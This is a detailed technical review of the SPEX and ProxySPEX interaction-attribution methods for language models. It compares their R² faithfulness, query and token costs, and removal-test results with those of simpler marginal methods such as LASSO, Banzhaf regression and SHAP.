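The ProxySHAP benchmark compares interaction methods with one another. Anyone deciding whether to look for interactions at all needs to see how these methods compare with simpler ones that give each feature a single score. The developers of SPEX and ProxySPEX report that each is about 20% more faithful than the simpler methods. That figure is an average of very uneven results, and it applies to prompts with about half their content hidden.

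### Tasks, inputs and models

Both papers use film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP. The ProxySPEX paper adds MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

| Task | Features | SPEX paper | ProxySPEX paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 160 reviews, 8–2,047 words | 20 reviews, 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 100 questions, 8–127 sentences | 50 questions, 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | words | 100 passages, 32–1,023 words | 50 passages, 256–512 words |
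| MS-COCO | image patches and caption words | – | 50 captioned images, 60–85 features |

Kang and colleagues sorted the reviews by length into eight groups of 20. Nearly all came from IMDb, with eight short ones from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Both papers used DistilBERT to classify the reviews. For MS-COCO, Butler and colleagues cut each photograph into 48 patches and measured how well CLIP matched it with its caption.

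The ProxySPEX paper is inconsistent about which model answered the questions in its experiments. The main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for both, with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Kang and colleagues used that same model, and much of the appendix's wording matches the SPEX paper, so this detail may be left over from there. The main text could equally be wrong.

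The paper also defines the value function inconsistently, as the perplexity of the original answer in the main text and as the logarithm of that perplexity in the appendix. This could change the results, because R² depends on which scale is used. For example, if two sentences each make a one-token answer ten times as likely, its perplexity could be 100 with neither sentence, 10 with either and 1 with both. On the log scale, the two effects add, so an additive surrogate has an R² of 1. On the raw scale, the best additive surrogate reaches only 0.75, and the remaining variance counts as an interaction.

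The small number of inputs is a bigger concern than the number of test masks, because texts of the same length can differ a lot in how strongly their words interact. With 1,000 masks, the sampling error in R² for one input is roughly 0.02, and averaging over 20 or 50 inputs reduces it further.

### SPEX on long inputs

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with LIME, SHAP and Banzhaf values, all computed from a fixed number of masks. The table covers inputs of 64 features or more, with SPEX at its largest setting (b = 8). The Banzhaf regression was always the best marginal method, sometimes tied with LIME.

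| Input | SPEX R² | Best marginal R² | Gain | Relative gain | Share of the remainder recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 32% | 62% |
| Reviews, 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 30% | 51% |
| Reviews, 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 23% | 37% |
| Reviews, 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 20% | 31% |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 20% | 29% |
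| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 70% | 30% |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 56% | 42% |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 9% | 7% |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 15% | 13% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 19% | 21% |

SPEX scores higher in every row of the table, but the margin varies widely. The SPEX paper's abstract gives the advantage on large inputs as "up to 20%", and its introduction gives it as roughly 20% across datasets. Neither passage specifies whether this is a difference in R² or a ratio. In the table, SPEX's R² is higher by 0.04 to 0.24, or 9% to 70% in relative terms, and the average difference is 0.14. Including the shorter inputs, where SPEX does best, raises that average to 0.19, close to the reported 20% if it is read as a difference.

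The relative gain can be misleading because it is largest where the marginal methods do worst. On DROP passages of 64 to 127 words, a 70% relative gain still leaves about half the variance unexplained. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) repeats the 20% figure while discussing HotpotQA, where the relative gain is 19% for the longest inputs and 129% for the shortest. For the shortest inputs, R² rises from 0.38 to 0.87.

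On reviews of 256 to 511 words, the R² values correspond to a root-mean-square error of about 62% of the standard deviation of the classifier's output for the additive surrogate, and about 49% for SPEX. That is a real improvement, but the SPEX surrogate's predictions for individual masks would still often be well off.

The paper's table has no standard errors. On DROP, the gain falls from 0.24 to 0.04 between neighbouring length groups, which probably contain about 20 passages each. Some of that fall may be chance, so any single row is weak evidence.

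### Why additive methods level off

No additive surrogate can have an R² higher than the share of variance due to single features. Kang and colleagues show more generally that the best surrogate with interactions up to a given order keeps all the true Fourier coefficients up to that order, and that its error is the sum of the squares of the remaining coefficients.

The Banzhaf regressions in the table are very close to the best fit possible with single-word scores alone. Fitting n scores to N queries by least squares adds an error of roughly n/N times the variance that the scores can't explain. For a 400-word review with 35,000 queries, this error is about 0.4% of the total variance. So single words account for about 62% of the variance on reviews of this length, and interactions for the other 38%.

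The last column of the table divides the gain by the variance that the marginal method leaves unexplained, which shows how much of the interaction variance SPEX recovers. On reviews, this share falls from 62% to 29% as the text gets longer. On DROP passages of 256 to 511 words, it is only 7%, even though interactions account for more than half the variance there. SPEX therefore scores low on DROP because it missed most of the interactions, not because the words hardly interact.

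These shares are lower bounds, because SPEX also leaves out some single-word coefficients. On reviews of 256 to 511 words, it kept about 100 coefficients in total, fewer than one per word. The SPEX surrogate therefore misses some of the variance that the Banzhaf regression explains, and its interactions must make up for it. Adding the missing single-word terms should raise the surrogate's R² without extra queries, though Kang and colleagues don't report trying this.

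HotpotQA shows how the R² of marginal methods can be limited to a low value. Suppose the model gives its original answer only when r particular sentences are all present. Single features then account for r / (2^r − 1) of the variance of this AND term, which is 67% for two sentences, 43% for three and 27% for four. The marginal methods' R² on HotpotQA is between 0.38 and 0.53, about what one would expect if answers typically needed two to four sentences together. The real functions are surely messier, but an additive score of 0.4 is compatible with a very simple rule and doesn't imply that the model's behaviour is complicated.

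### Short inputs

On short inputs, Kang and colleagues could also run interaction indices that list every set up to a given order. Faith-Banzhaf was the strongest of these. The table shows the highest order they ran in each group.

| Input | Best marginal R² | Faith-Banzhaf R² (order) | SPEX R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.98 (3) | 0.97 |
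| Reviews, 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 (2) | 0.93 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 (2) | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 (4) | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.72 (3) | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 (2) | 0.57 |

Faith-Banzhaf matches SPEX on the shortest reviews and beats it narrowly in three other groups. According to a figure caption in the SPEX paper, SPEX uniformly outperforms all baselines on reviews, but Faith-Banzhaf scored 0.98 against 0.97 for SPEX in one group of reviews. The marginal Banzhaf regression's score of 0.49 for HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences looks odd, because LIME scored 0.39 there and the two methods are within 0.02 of each other in every other group. If 0.49 is a misprint for 0.39, the gain from SPEX in that group is 0.28, not 0.18.

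For HotpotQA, pairs alone do slightly better than SPEX at 32 to 63 sentences. The comparison at 64 to 127 sentences is therefore less informative than it could be, because it compares SPEX only with marginal methods, which give each sentence one score. An input of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, and SPEX used about 31,000 queries on inputs of that size. A regression with a term for every pair should be feasible on an ordinary server and would be a more demanding baseline. Reviews of 1,000 words have half a million pairs, so the same regression would not be an easy alternative there.

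The other two indices had some extremely low R² scores. Third-order Shapley-Taylor averaged −710.85 on reviews of 16 to 31 words, and second-order Faith-Shap averaged −19.14 on the shortest HotpotQA inputs. R² has no lower limit, so a single failed fit can dominate an average over 20 inputs. These scores are evidence that the estimates were unstable at this budget, but they don't show how well the indices would do if computed exactly.

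### ProxySPEX against LASSO

Butler and colleagues used LASSO as their only marginal baseline because SHAP had scored below zero in the earlier experiments. They report that ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average across the four datasets, depending on the number of queries. They round this to 20% in the abstract.

Again, the paper doesn't specify whether these gains are relative or in points of R², and it plots the scores for each task without giving a table. If LASSO scores 0.62 on a review, as the additive methods did in the SPEX experiments, a 20% relative gain raises R² to 0.74, while a gain of 20 points raises it to 0.82.

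The plots consistently show LASSO leveling off as the number of queries grows while ProxySPEX keeps improving, so the gap widens. The n/N rule accounts for the plateau. For a 400-word review, the budgets in these tests range from about 6,900 to 27,700 queries. Least squares would lose about 0.02 of R² to estimation error at the smallest budget and about 0.005 at the largest, so quadrupling the queries raises an additive method's R² by less than 0.02. LASSO gains even less because its penalty already reduces estimation error. ProxySPEX can use the extra queries to find more interactions.

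This is fairly strong evidence that ProxySPEX finds real interactions. A surrogate that scores above the additive ceiling on fresh masks must contain some real interactions, because no set of single-feature scores could reach that score. It isn't evidence that each interaction on the list is real. When R² is below 0.5, as it is for SPEX on the longer DROP passages (0.48), two surrogates with the same score could have no coefficients in common, since each could account for a different part of the variance.

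### Prompts with half the words missing

All of these scores come from random masks that hide about half the features. If there are 400 features, such a mask keeps 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that it keeps 360 or more is below 1 in 10^60.

A surrogate could therefore be wrong about every prompt that keeps more than 300 of its 400 words, and its measured R² would be the same. Yet people usually want an explanation of the full prompt. They ask what would have happened without a particular sentence or two documents, and answering that requires masks that keep nearly all of the prompt.

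Removing a sentence can have a different effect under random masks than it does near the full prompt. Suppose three sentences in a prompt each state the answer. Deleting any one of them from the full prompt changes nothing. Under random masks, the other two are both missing a quarter of the time, and then the third matters a great deal. Each sentence therefore gets a positive Banzhaf value. A perfect surrogate would also contain the interactions that cancel these effects near the full prompt, but an approximate one may leave some of them out, and R² over random masks barely reflects the omission.

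Butler and colleagues chose the metric anyway because a high R² guarantees that the Fourier coefficients are accurate overall, and all the common indices can be computed from those coefficients. The metric also tests prediction. In their 2026 overview, they describe faithfulness as accuracy on ablations the method hasn't seen, which requires no human judgment about what a good explanation looks like.

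These are good reasons to use R² to compare SPEX, ProxySPEX, LASSO and Banzhaf regression, which are all meant to predict the output over the same distribution of masks. They are weaker reasons to use it to judge whether an explanation of the full prompt is correct. Even when the coefficients are accurate, an index computed from them may not be, because adding up many coefficients can magnify small errors. Tests that remove the highest-ranked features from the full prompt check the explanation more directly.

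### Why SHAP scores below zero

SHAP's R² falls from 0.62 on the shortest reviews to −17.31 on the longest. Shapley values aren't meant to predict masked outputs, so the negative score doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP is far worse than no explanation at all. KernelSHAP, the version that Kang and colleagues ran, also gives most weight to masks that keep very few features or nearly all of them, and the test leaves those masks out.

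An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let f be the square of the share of words kept, so it is 0 with no words and 1 with all of them. All n words play the same role, so each has a Shapley value of 1/n, and the SHAP surrogate predicts the share itself. With half the words kept, it predicts 0.5, but the true value is 0.25.

For a 400-word text, random masks keep close to half the words, and f has a standard deviation of only about 0.025. The surrogate's error of 0.25 is ten times as large, which gives an R² of about −98. For a 16-word text, f varies more and R² is about −2.4. So R² gets worse with length even though the function is the same.

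In this example the Banzhaf values are also exactly 1/n, so the Banzhaf regression gives every word the same score as SHAP. But it fits its own constant, and for 400 words its R² is 0.999. The whole difference between −98 and 0.999 comes from that constant, which has nothing to do with which words matter.

Real reviews are less tidy, and SHAP's scores for individual words may well be worse too, but the negative R² values in the SPEX paper are poor evidence of that. A fairer test would refit the constant, and perhaps the overall scale, before computing R². Kang and colleagues report no such test, so LASSO and the Banzhaf regression are more informative baselines.

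### Placeholder tokens and unnatural text

Both papers mask text with placeholder tokens, so a 400-word review becomes about 200 words scattered among 200 placeholders, which few people could follow. If the placeholders themselves affect the model's output, a faithful surrogate will reproduce that effect.

Other researchers have found that the choice of replacement affects faithfulness scores. *ICE* (2026) compares deletion with another way of removing text on seven language models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral. It tests attributions based on attention and gradients, and measures how often they beat random ones. Deletion gives higher scores on the short texts of SST-2, which come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but lower scores for most models on the long reviews from IMDb. Kang and colleagues drew their reviews from the same two sources, so their results might also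 change with a different way of masking, possibly in different directions for short and long texts.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a related problem for images, where the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed parts, such as noise or plausible image content. Its tests add or remove features in order of importance rather than measure R² over random masks, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

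There is a ceiling on how faithful additive explanations can be under any kind of masking, but its height depends on the kind used. Deleting sentences might leave more natural text and weaker interactions than replacing them with placeholders, or it might do the opposite. Running the same inputs with two or three kinds of masking would settle this, but neither paper includes that comparison.

### Newer and larger models

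The largest language model in these faithfulness tests has 8 billion parameters according to the main text of the ProxySPEX paper, but 3 billion according to the appendix. Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini and to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which answers questions about images, but only on single examples, and they give no R² for either model.

A limited search found no test of either method's faithfulness on a newer or larger language model. The later benchmark by Thies and colleagues includes no generative language model, and an April 2026 overview by the methods' developers repeats the earlier results. Sanchez and Yu wrote in November 2026 that SPEX has been "tested only on a handful of datasets". Yu is a co-author of both methods, so this assessment is unlikely to be hostile. Their framework sets a standard of tests on at least dozens of diverse tasks, which they say SPEX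 only partly meets.

It's hard to predict how the results would change with a stronger model. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and a model that has memorized the relevant articles could give the same answer with most of the sentences hidden. Its output would then vary less, and the remaining variation might have little to do with combining facts. But a model better at combining evidence might depend on larger sets of sentences, which would lower the additive ceiling and make the interactions harder to find.

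The effect of answer length is also an open question. In both question-answering tasks, the model was prompted to keep its answers as short as possible, so f usually summarised the probability of a few tokens. A long answer contains many statements that may depend on different parts of the prompt. Averaging over all its tokens would mix their interactions, and the spectrum could be much less sparse than in these tests.

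## What the explanations cost in queries and time

In tests on long inputs, SPEX needed tens of thousands of model queries to explain a single answer. ProxySPEX reduces this to thousands, which is still far more than it takes to answer a simpler question about the same prompt, such as what happens after deleting one sentence.

### SPEX's query count

Kang and colleagues give the number of queries as roughly

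C · 2^b · t · log n

where C = 3 is the number of random matrices, 2^b the number of masks in a batch, and t = 5 the number of errors the code corrects. The exact counts are:

| Features | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 37–92 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 27,648 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 216–466 | 2,208 | 8,832 | 35,328 |
| 467–973 | 2,448 | 9,792 | 39,168 |
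| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

The number of queries depends mostly on b. Increasing the number of features from 100 to 1,000 adds only 37% more queries. The count rises in steps because BCH codes come in fixed lengths, so at b = 8, adding a 216th word to a text requires 3,840 extra queries.

The slow growth with n makes long inputs look a little easier to explain than they are. With b fixed at 8, R² on film reviews fell steadily as the reviews got longer, so keeping the accuracy constant would probably require a larger b.

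Butler and colleagues say SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. No setting of b gives that number, since b = 7 takes 15,744 queries and b = 8 takes 31,488. The approximate formula gives about 17,700 at b = 8 with a natural logarithm and 25,500 with a base-2 logarithm, so 20,000 is probably a rounded value of the formula. Each R² score in the SPEX paper for inputs of this length took 31,488 queries.

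### ProxySPEX's budget

ProxySPEX has no built-in query count. Butler and colleagues set its budget to

α · n · log₂ n

and tried α = 2, 4, 6 and 8. For 100 features this comes to between 1,300 and 5,300 queries, and for 400 features to between 6,900 and 27,700. For 1,000 features it would be between 19,900 and 79,700. The upper end overtakes SPEX's count at b = 8 once an input has about 540 features, so the formula alone doesn't make ProxySPEX cheaper. Any saving has to come from reaching a given R² at a smaller α.

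The formula is based on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Its bounds suggest that the number of measurements should grow with the number of large coefficients times the logarithm of the number of candidates. There are about n^d candidate interactions up to order d, so the logarithm is about d·log n. Assuming the number of large coefficients is proportional to n, the product is proportional to n·log n.

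Butler and colleagues call this a heuristic and say the bounds don't apply directly. The bounds are for a kind of linear programming, whereas ProxySPEX fits greedy trees. The assumption about the number of large coefficients is also doubtful. In their tests, about 200 coefficients were enough for film reviews of several hundred words and for captioned images with fewer than 90 features. If 200 were enough at any length, the compressed-sensing estimate for interactions up to order 5 would be about 7,300 queries for 400 features and 8,600 for 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The n·log n rule nearly triples the budget for the same increase in features.

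The rule makes more sense as a starting point. Butler and colleagues themselves went as low as α ≈ 0.38 when they reused existing training runs.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

ProxySPEX reportedly needs about a tenth of SPEX's queries to reach the same R². This doesn't mean that ProxySPEX is more faithful, or that it always runs on a tenth of the budget. On film reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX reached an average R² of 0.76 with 35,328 queries. If the ratio holds there, ProxySPEX would need about 3,500. For a 400-word review, that is half the smallest budget in the main faithfulness tests.

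Butler and colleagues demonstrated the saving on two tasks, film reviews with DistilBERT and captioned images with CLIP. They report no such ratio for HotpotQA or DROP, the two tasks with a generative model. Measuring it there would probably have taken many more SPEX queries, because SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. In their conclusion, however, they give the figure for experiments on all four datasets, and they repeat it in their 2026 overview without naming the tasks.

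The counts above help explain why. A budget of 5,300 queries on 100 features is enough for SPEX with b = 5, which takes 3,936 queries, but not with b = 6. SPEX then has 32 bins per matrix in which to separate 100 single-feature coefficients and all the interactions.

Kang and colleagues were more positive about small budgets, reporting that SPEX often beat linear and second-order models even at b = 4. But their tests included many short inputs, for which b = 4 is not a small budget. An input with 8 to 11 features gets 1,008 queries at that setting and has only 256 to 2,048 possible masks. Butler and colleagues used inputs with at least 60 features, so their result is more relevant to someone with a long prompt and a few thousand queries. It favours ProxySPEX or plain LASSO over SPEX.

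### Running time

ProxySPEX reduced running time by a smaller factor than it reduced queries. It reached the same R² about 3 times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and about 5 times as fast on CLIP.

ProxySPEX's overall speedup is smaller than its tenfold saving in queries, mostly because fitting the trees takes time. Suppose SPEX takes 100 seconds to run its queries and almost no time to decode. ProxySPEX then needs 10 seconds for its queries. If it is three times faster overall, it finishes in 33 seconds, 23 of which go to fitting. If it is five times faster, fitting takes 10 of its 20 seconds. When both methods use the same number of masks, SPEX is often faster.

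DistilBERT and CLIP are small models that run quickly. With a large language model, queries take up nearly all the time, so the speedup should approach the ratio of the query counts. In the attention-head experiment, for example, 5,000 evaluations of an 8-billion-parameter model took about two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor, and a few minutes of tree fitting would add little to that.

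Older interaction indices can be slow to compute even when the queries take little compute. Kang and colleagues could not compute the Shapley-Taylor index within thirty minutes on DROP or HotpotQA.

Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. If each query takes two seconds and a server handles 50 at a time, 5,300 queries take three and a half minutes and 31,488 take 21 minutes.

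### A token bill for one answer

Suppose someone wants to explain one short answer about a document of 100 paragraphs, each 250 tokens long. Each paragraph is a feature, and the prompt is about 25,000 tokens. Replacing words with placeholder tokens keeps the masked prompts about as long as the original.

| Method | Queries | Input tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO with a very small budget | 32 | 0.8 |
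| Delete each paragraph in turn | 101 | 2.5 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 1,329 | 33 |
| Delete each paragraph and each pair | 5,051 | 126 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 5,315 | 133 |
| SPEX, b = 6 | 7,872 | 197 |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 | 787 |

At an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens, the original question costs 2.5 cents. Explaining the answer costs $33 to $133 with ProxySPEX and $787 with SPEX at b = 8. These costs are proportional to the token price, so at $5 per million tokens they are five times as high.

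Explaining a single answer takes this many queries and this much time. That may be acceptable for investigating one serious error, but not for checking every response a product gives. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX may need too many queries for many applications.

The choice of features affects the number of queries and tokens even more than the choice of method does. The same document has roughly 19,000 words, so with words as features, ProxySPEX at α = 2 would need 540,000 queries and 13.5 billion tokens. Explaining the answer by paragraph first, then splitting only the few paragraphs that matter into sentences, would take far fewer of both, but it could miss an interaction with a paragraph that seemed unimportant.

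Deleting features instead of replacing them roughly halves the number of tokens under random masks. Caching helps little, because a server can reuse its work on an earlier prompt only up to the first point where the new prompt differs, and random masks differ almost immediately. Even a perfect cache would save only about 11% for the 5,315 masks in the table. Deleting one paragraph at a time leaves everything before that paragraph unchanged, so caching then saves about half.

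Checking the explanation takes extra tokens too. The 1,000 fresh masks that Butler and colleagues used to measure R² would add 25 million tokens here, almost as many as the smallest ProxySPEX run.

The table also includes a simpler method, which deletes each paragraph alone and each pair of paragraphs from the full prompt. This takes 5,051 queries, slightly fewer than ProxySPEX at α = 8. It measures each pair's interaction directly, without assuming sparsity or hierarchy, but it can't find interactions among three or more paragraphs, and its results describe only nearly complete prompts. With 400 features it would take about 80,000 queries, so it's practical only for fairly short lists of features.

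### Access to log-probabilities

The usual value function for generated text requires log-probabilities, which not every provider returns.

One-word answers, such as the "True" or "False" that Kang and colleagues requested from GPT-4o mini, are the easy case because the provider only needs to return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

A longer answer is harder to score because a model given a masked prompt will often write a different answer. The original answer therefore has to be included in the input, and the server has to return log-probabilities for the input tokens. People who host their own models can set this up. According to the Hugging Face forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, Hugging Face's text-generation server returns these log-probabilities if the user turns on a launch option and asks for them in each request.

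Commercial access to log-probabilities has become less reliable. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user writes that the GPT-5 series returns an error stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". A developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got log-probabilities from those two models by switching reasoning off, but received an empty list when also requesting output in a fixed format.

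Google went through a similar change. Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. Later, a user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them had suddenly started to fail on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, though the older 2.5 Flash still did. These are individual users' reports about particular versions, so anyone planning thousands of queries should test the exact model first.

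Without log-probabilities, one can set f to 1 if the model's answer to a masked prompt matches its original answer and 0 if it doesn't, since both algorithms accept any number as the value of f. But a single yes-or-no result is a noisy measure of a probability, so this would take more masks or several samples per mask. Reasoning models add to the time because they may write a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

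### Software

The maintained versions of SPEX and ProxySPEX are in *shapiq* 1.8.0, released on 20 October 2026. The user supplies a query budget and a function that takes a table of masks and returns one number for each mask. The library's example for ProxySPEX sets the budget to 2,000, which corresponds to α = 2 for about 140 features.

Three details can trip up a new user:

- A plain installation includes neither the package that SPEX needs for its error-correcting code nor the boosting library that ProxySPEX uses by default.
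- Since release 1.5.0, the library's general explainers return Shapley values for single features unless the user asks for interactions.
- Release 1.8.0 fixed an error in which ProxySPEX applied the final conversion to its default index twice. It would be wise to recompute default scores from earlier releases.

The same release moved the step that reads Fourier coefficients off the trees from Python to faster C++ code.

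### Estimating every single deletion at once

Leave-one-out attribution measures only what each part of a prompt does by itself, by deleting one part at a time. For a prompt with n parts, this takes n queries in addition to the original one. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate all n effects with a number of model calls that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

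Their method lets a part of the prompt be partly deleted. Each part i has a weight w_i between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted), which the software applies by gradually masking the model's attention to that part. The output f is then a smooth function of the weights, and one can expand it around the full prompt, where all weights are 0. The effect of deleting part i alone is

f(only i deleted) − f(full prompt) = a_i + A_ii + (third-order term) + …

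Here a_i is the slope of f in the direction of w_i, and A is the matrix of second-order coefficients. One backward pass through the network, the calculation used in training, gives all the slopes. Finding all of A would take a lot of computation, but only its diagonal matters here, and estimating the diagonal takes little computation.

The method estimates the diagonal of A by multiplying A by a random vector g, then multiplying each entry of the result by the matching entry of g. Automatic differentiation can compute A·g without computing A. For example, two parts might have A₁₁ = 2, A₂₂ = −1 and A₁₂ = A₂₁ = 5. For g = (1, 1), A·g is (7, 4), and multiplying by g leaves it unchanged. For g = (1, −1), A·g is (−3, 6), which becomes (−3, −6). The average of the two results is (2, −1), the diagonal of A, because the off-diagonal 5s cancel. Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead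 of signs so that the same idea works for the third order and above.

That 5 is the interaction between the two parts. SPEX and ProxySPEX use their queries to search for interactions. This method treats them as noise and averages them away, so it can't report any.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. It requires the combined size of all the coefficients of order r to shrink faster than 1/B^r for any B, up to a constant that doesn't grow with the prompt. The higher orders are then small enough to ignore, and the interactions don't produce too much noise. To get every effect to within an error of ε, with 99% probability, the method needs on the order of

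√(log(1/ε)) / ε

calls. For ε = 0.1 this is about 15, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Some of the calls go to deleting the parts with the noisiest estimates one by one. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method limited to this kind of derivative query can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

Each of these calls takes more computation than an ordinary query because it also calculates higher derivatives. The calls require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on models available only through a commercial interface.

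The experimental evidence is thin. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt with 12 passages on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They directly deleted the passage containing the answer and used eight random vectors to estimate the effects of the other 11. The coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching technique. But they acknowledge that with only 12 passages, deleting each in turn may well be faster. It is still unknown whether stability holds for long prompts and large models, where the saving would matter.

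## Do the interactions point to what matters?

R² measures a surrogate's fit on prompts with about half their content missing. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers also check what the explanations reveal about the full prompt. They remove the features the surrogates rated most important, compare the interactions with evidence that people labelled, and examine a few individual prompts closely.

### The removal test

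The test starts from the full prompt. For a given number r, one looks for the mask m* that hides exactly r features and changes the surrogate's prediction most, in either direction. One then queries the real model on that mask and computes

Rem(r) = |f(full prompt) − f(m*)| / |f(full prompt)|

A higher score means the surrogate found features with more influence on the model. Both teams plotted results for r between 3 and 7, so the masks keep nearly the whole prompt.

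Interactions can affect which features are best to remove. Suppose sentences A and B add 4 to the output if both are present and nothing otherwise, while sentence C adds 1.5 by itself, so the full prompt scores 5.5. An additive surrogate fitted to random masks gives A and B a score of 2 each and C a score of 1.5. For r = 2 it selects A and B, and hiding them lowers the output to 1.5, which hiding A alone would also have done. A surrogate with a term for the pair selects A and C, and hiding them lowers the output to 0. The removal score is 4/5.5, or 0.73, for the additive surrogate and 1 for the other.

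### Choosing the features with an integer program

For an additive surrogate, finding m* only requires sorting the features by their scores. With interactions, the effect of hiding one feature depends on which others are hidden, and there are about 300 trillion ways to hide seven of 400 features.

Butler and colleagues turn the search into a linear integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. They first convert the surrogate to AND terms. Each term R gets a variable y_R, which is 1 if the term is active and 0 if it isn't, and each feature i has a variable y_i, which is 1 if the mask keeps it. The surrogate's prediction is then a plain weighted sum of these variables, subject to three constraints:

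- y_R ≤ y_Q for every subset Q of R, so a term can't be active unless all its features are kept.
- (sum of y_i over the features in R) ≤ |R| − 1 + y_R, so a term must be active if all its features are kept.
- (sum of all y_i) = n − r, so the mask hides exactly r features.

In the example, the solver minimises 4·y_AB + 1.5·y_C while keeping one sentence. The best solution keeps only A or only B, for a predicted output of 0. In a larger problem, without the second constraint, the solver could keep both A and B and still set y_AB to 0, leaving out the 4 that the pair adds. Removing sentences can raise or lower the prediction, so one solves the program once for the lowest prediction and once for the highest, and takes whichever is further from the prediction for the full prompt.

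Integer programs can take exponential time to solve, but here the short list of coefficients keeps the program small. For example, 200 sets of up to three features give at most 1,600 AND terms. According to Butler and colleagues, solving the program takes negligible time compared with querying the model and fitting the trees.

### What removal showed

Kang and colleagues compared how well SPEX, marginal methods and second-order interaction indices choose which features to remove. On inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX was about as good as the second-order indices on film reviews and better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA. It did better on HotpotQA even though second-order Faith-Banzhaf had a slightly higher R², so a method can choose better features to remove while predicting the model's output under random masks slightly less well. On longer inputs, the researchers couldn't compute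 the interaction indices, and SPEX beat all the marginal methods.

In their ProxySPEX paper, Butler and colleagues used 8·n·log₂ n queries per input. ProxySPEX found more influential features than LASSO, by over 20% according to the paper's abstract. SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews, and they attribute its weaker results elsewhere to its need for more queries. They used about 3,100 to 7,200 queries per input on HotpotQA, whereas Kang and colleagues used around 30,000 on inputs of similar length, so the two papers' results for SPEX don't conflict.

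The papers' text gives no scores for individual tasks, but the charts on the teams' conference posters show their approximate size.

| Task | Features | Chart scale for Rem(r) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.8–1.4 | Kang and colleagues |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 1.2–2.2 | Kang and colleagues |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.004–0.012 | Kang and colleagues |
| DROP | 64–127 | 0.008–0.014 | Kang and colleagues |
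| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.003–0.007 | Kang and colleagues |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.0035–0.0050 | Kang and colleagues |
| Film reviews | 256–512 | 0.8–1.2 | Butler and colleagues |
| MS-COCO | 60–85 | 0.20–0.35 | Butler and colleagues |

On film reviews, hiding a handful of words changed the classifier's score by about 100%. On the two question-answering tasks, the change was around 1% or less. If the model gave a one-token answer a probability of 0.80, a 1% change in its log-probability would lower it only to 0.798. Taken literally, this means that hiding the seven most important sentences out of about fifty barely affected the answer, which would be surprising for questions that depend on two or three particular sentences. The value function may have been on a different scale in these tests, or the model may have been able to answer many of the questions without the text. Either way, SPEX's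 lead on these tasks is hard to interpret.

The removal score divides by the full-text score, so a review whose full-text score is close to zero gets a very large removal score from a modest change. A few such reviews can dominate an average over 20. Adding a constant to f would also change every removal score without changing which features matter.

Neither paper compares its method with deleting each feature and each pair of features from the full prompt. For 100 features, this takes about as much compute, and it measures f on the kind of mask that the test uses. ProxySPEX might still do better by finding larger groups, but beating LASSO, which learns from random masks, doesn't show that.

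### Comparing interactions with human labels

HotpotQA comes with labels that mark the sentences a person needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues used these to score the ten most important interactions found by each method:

Recovery@10 = (1/10) · Σ (labelled sentences in interaction i) / (all sentences in interaction i)

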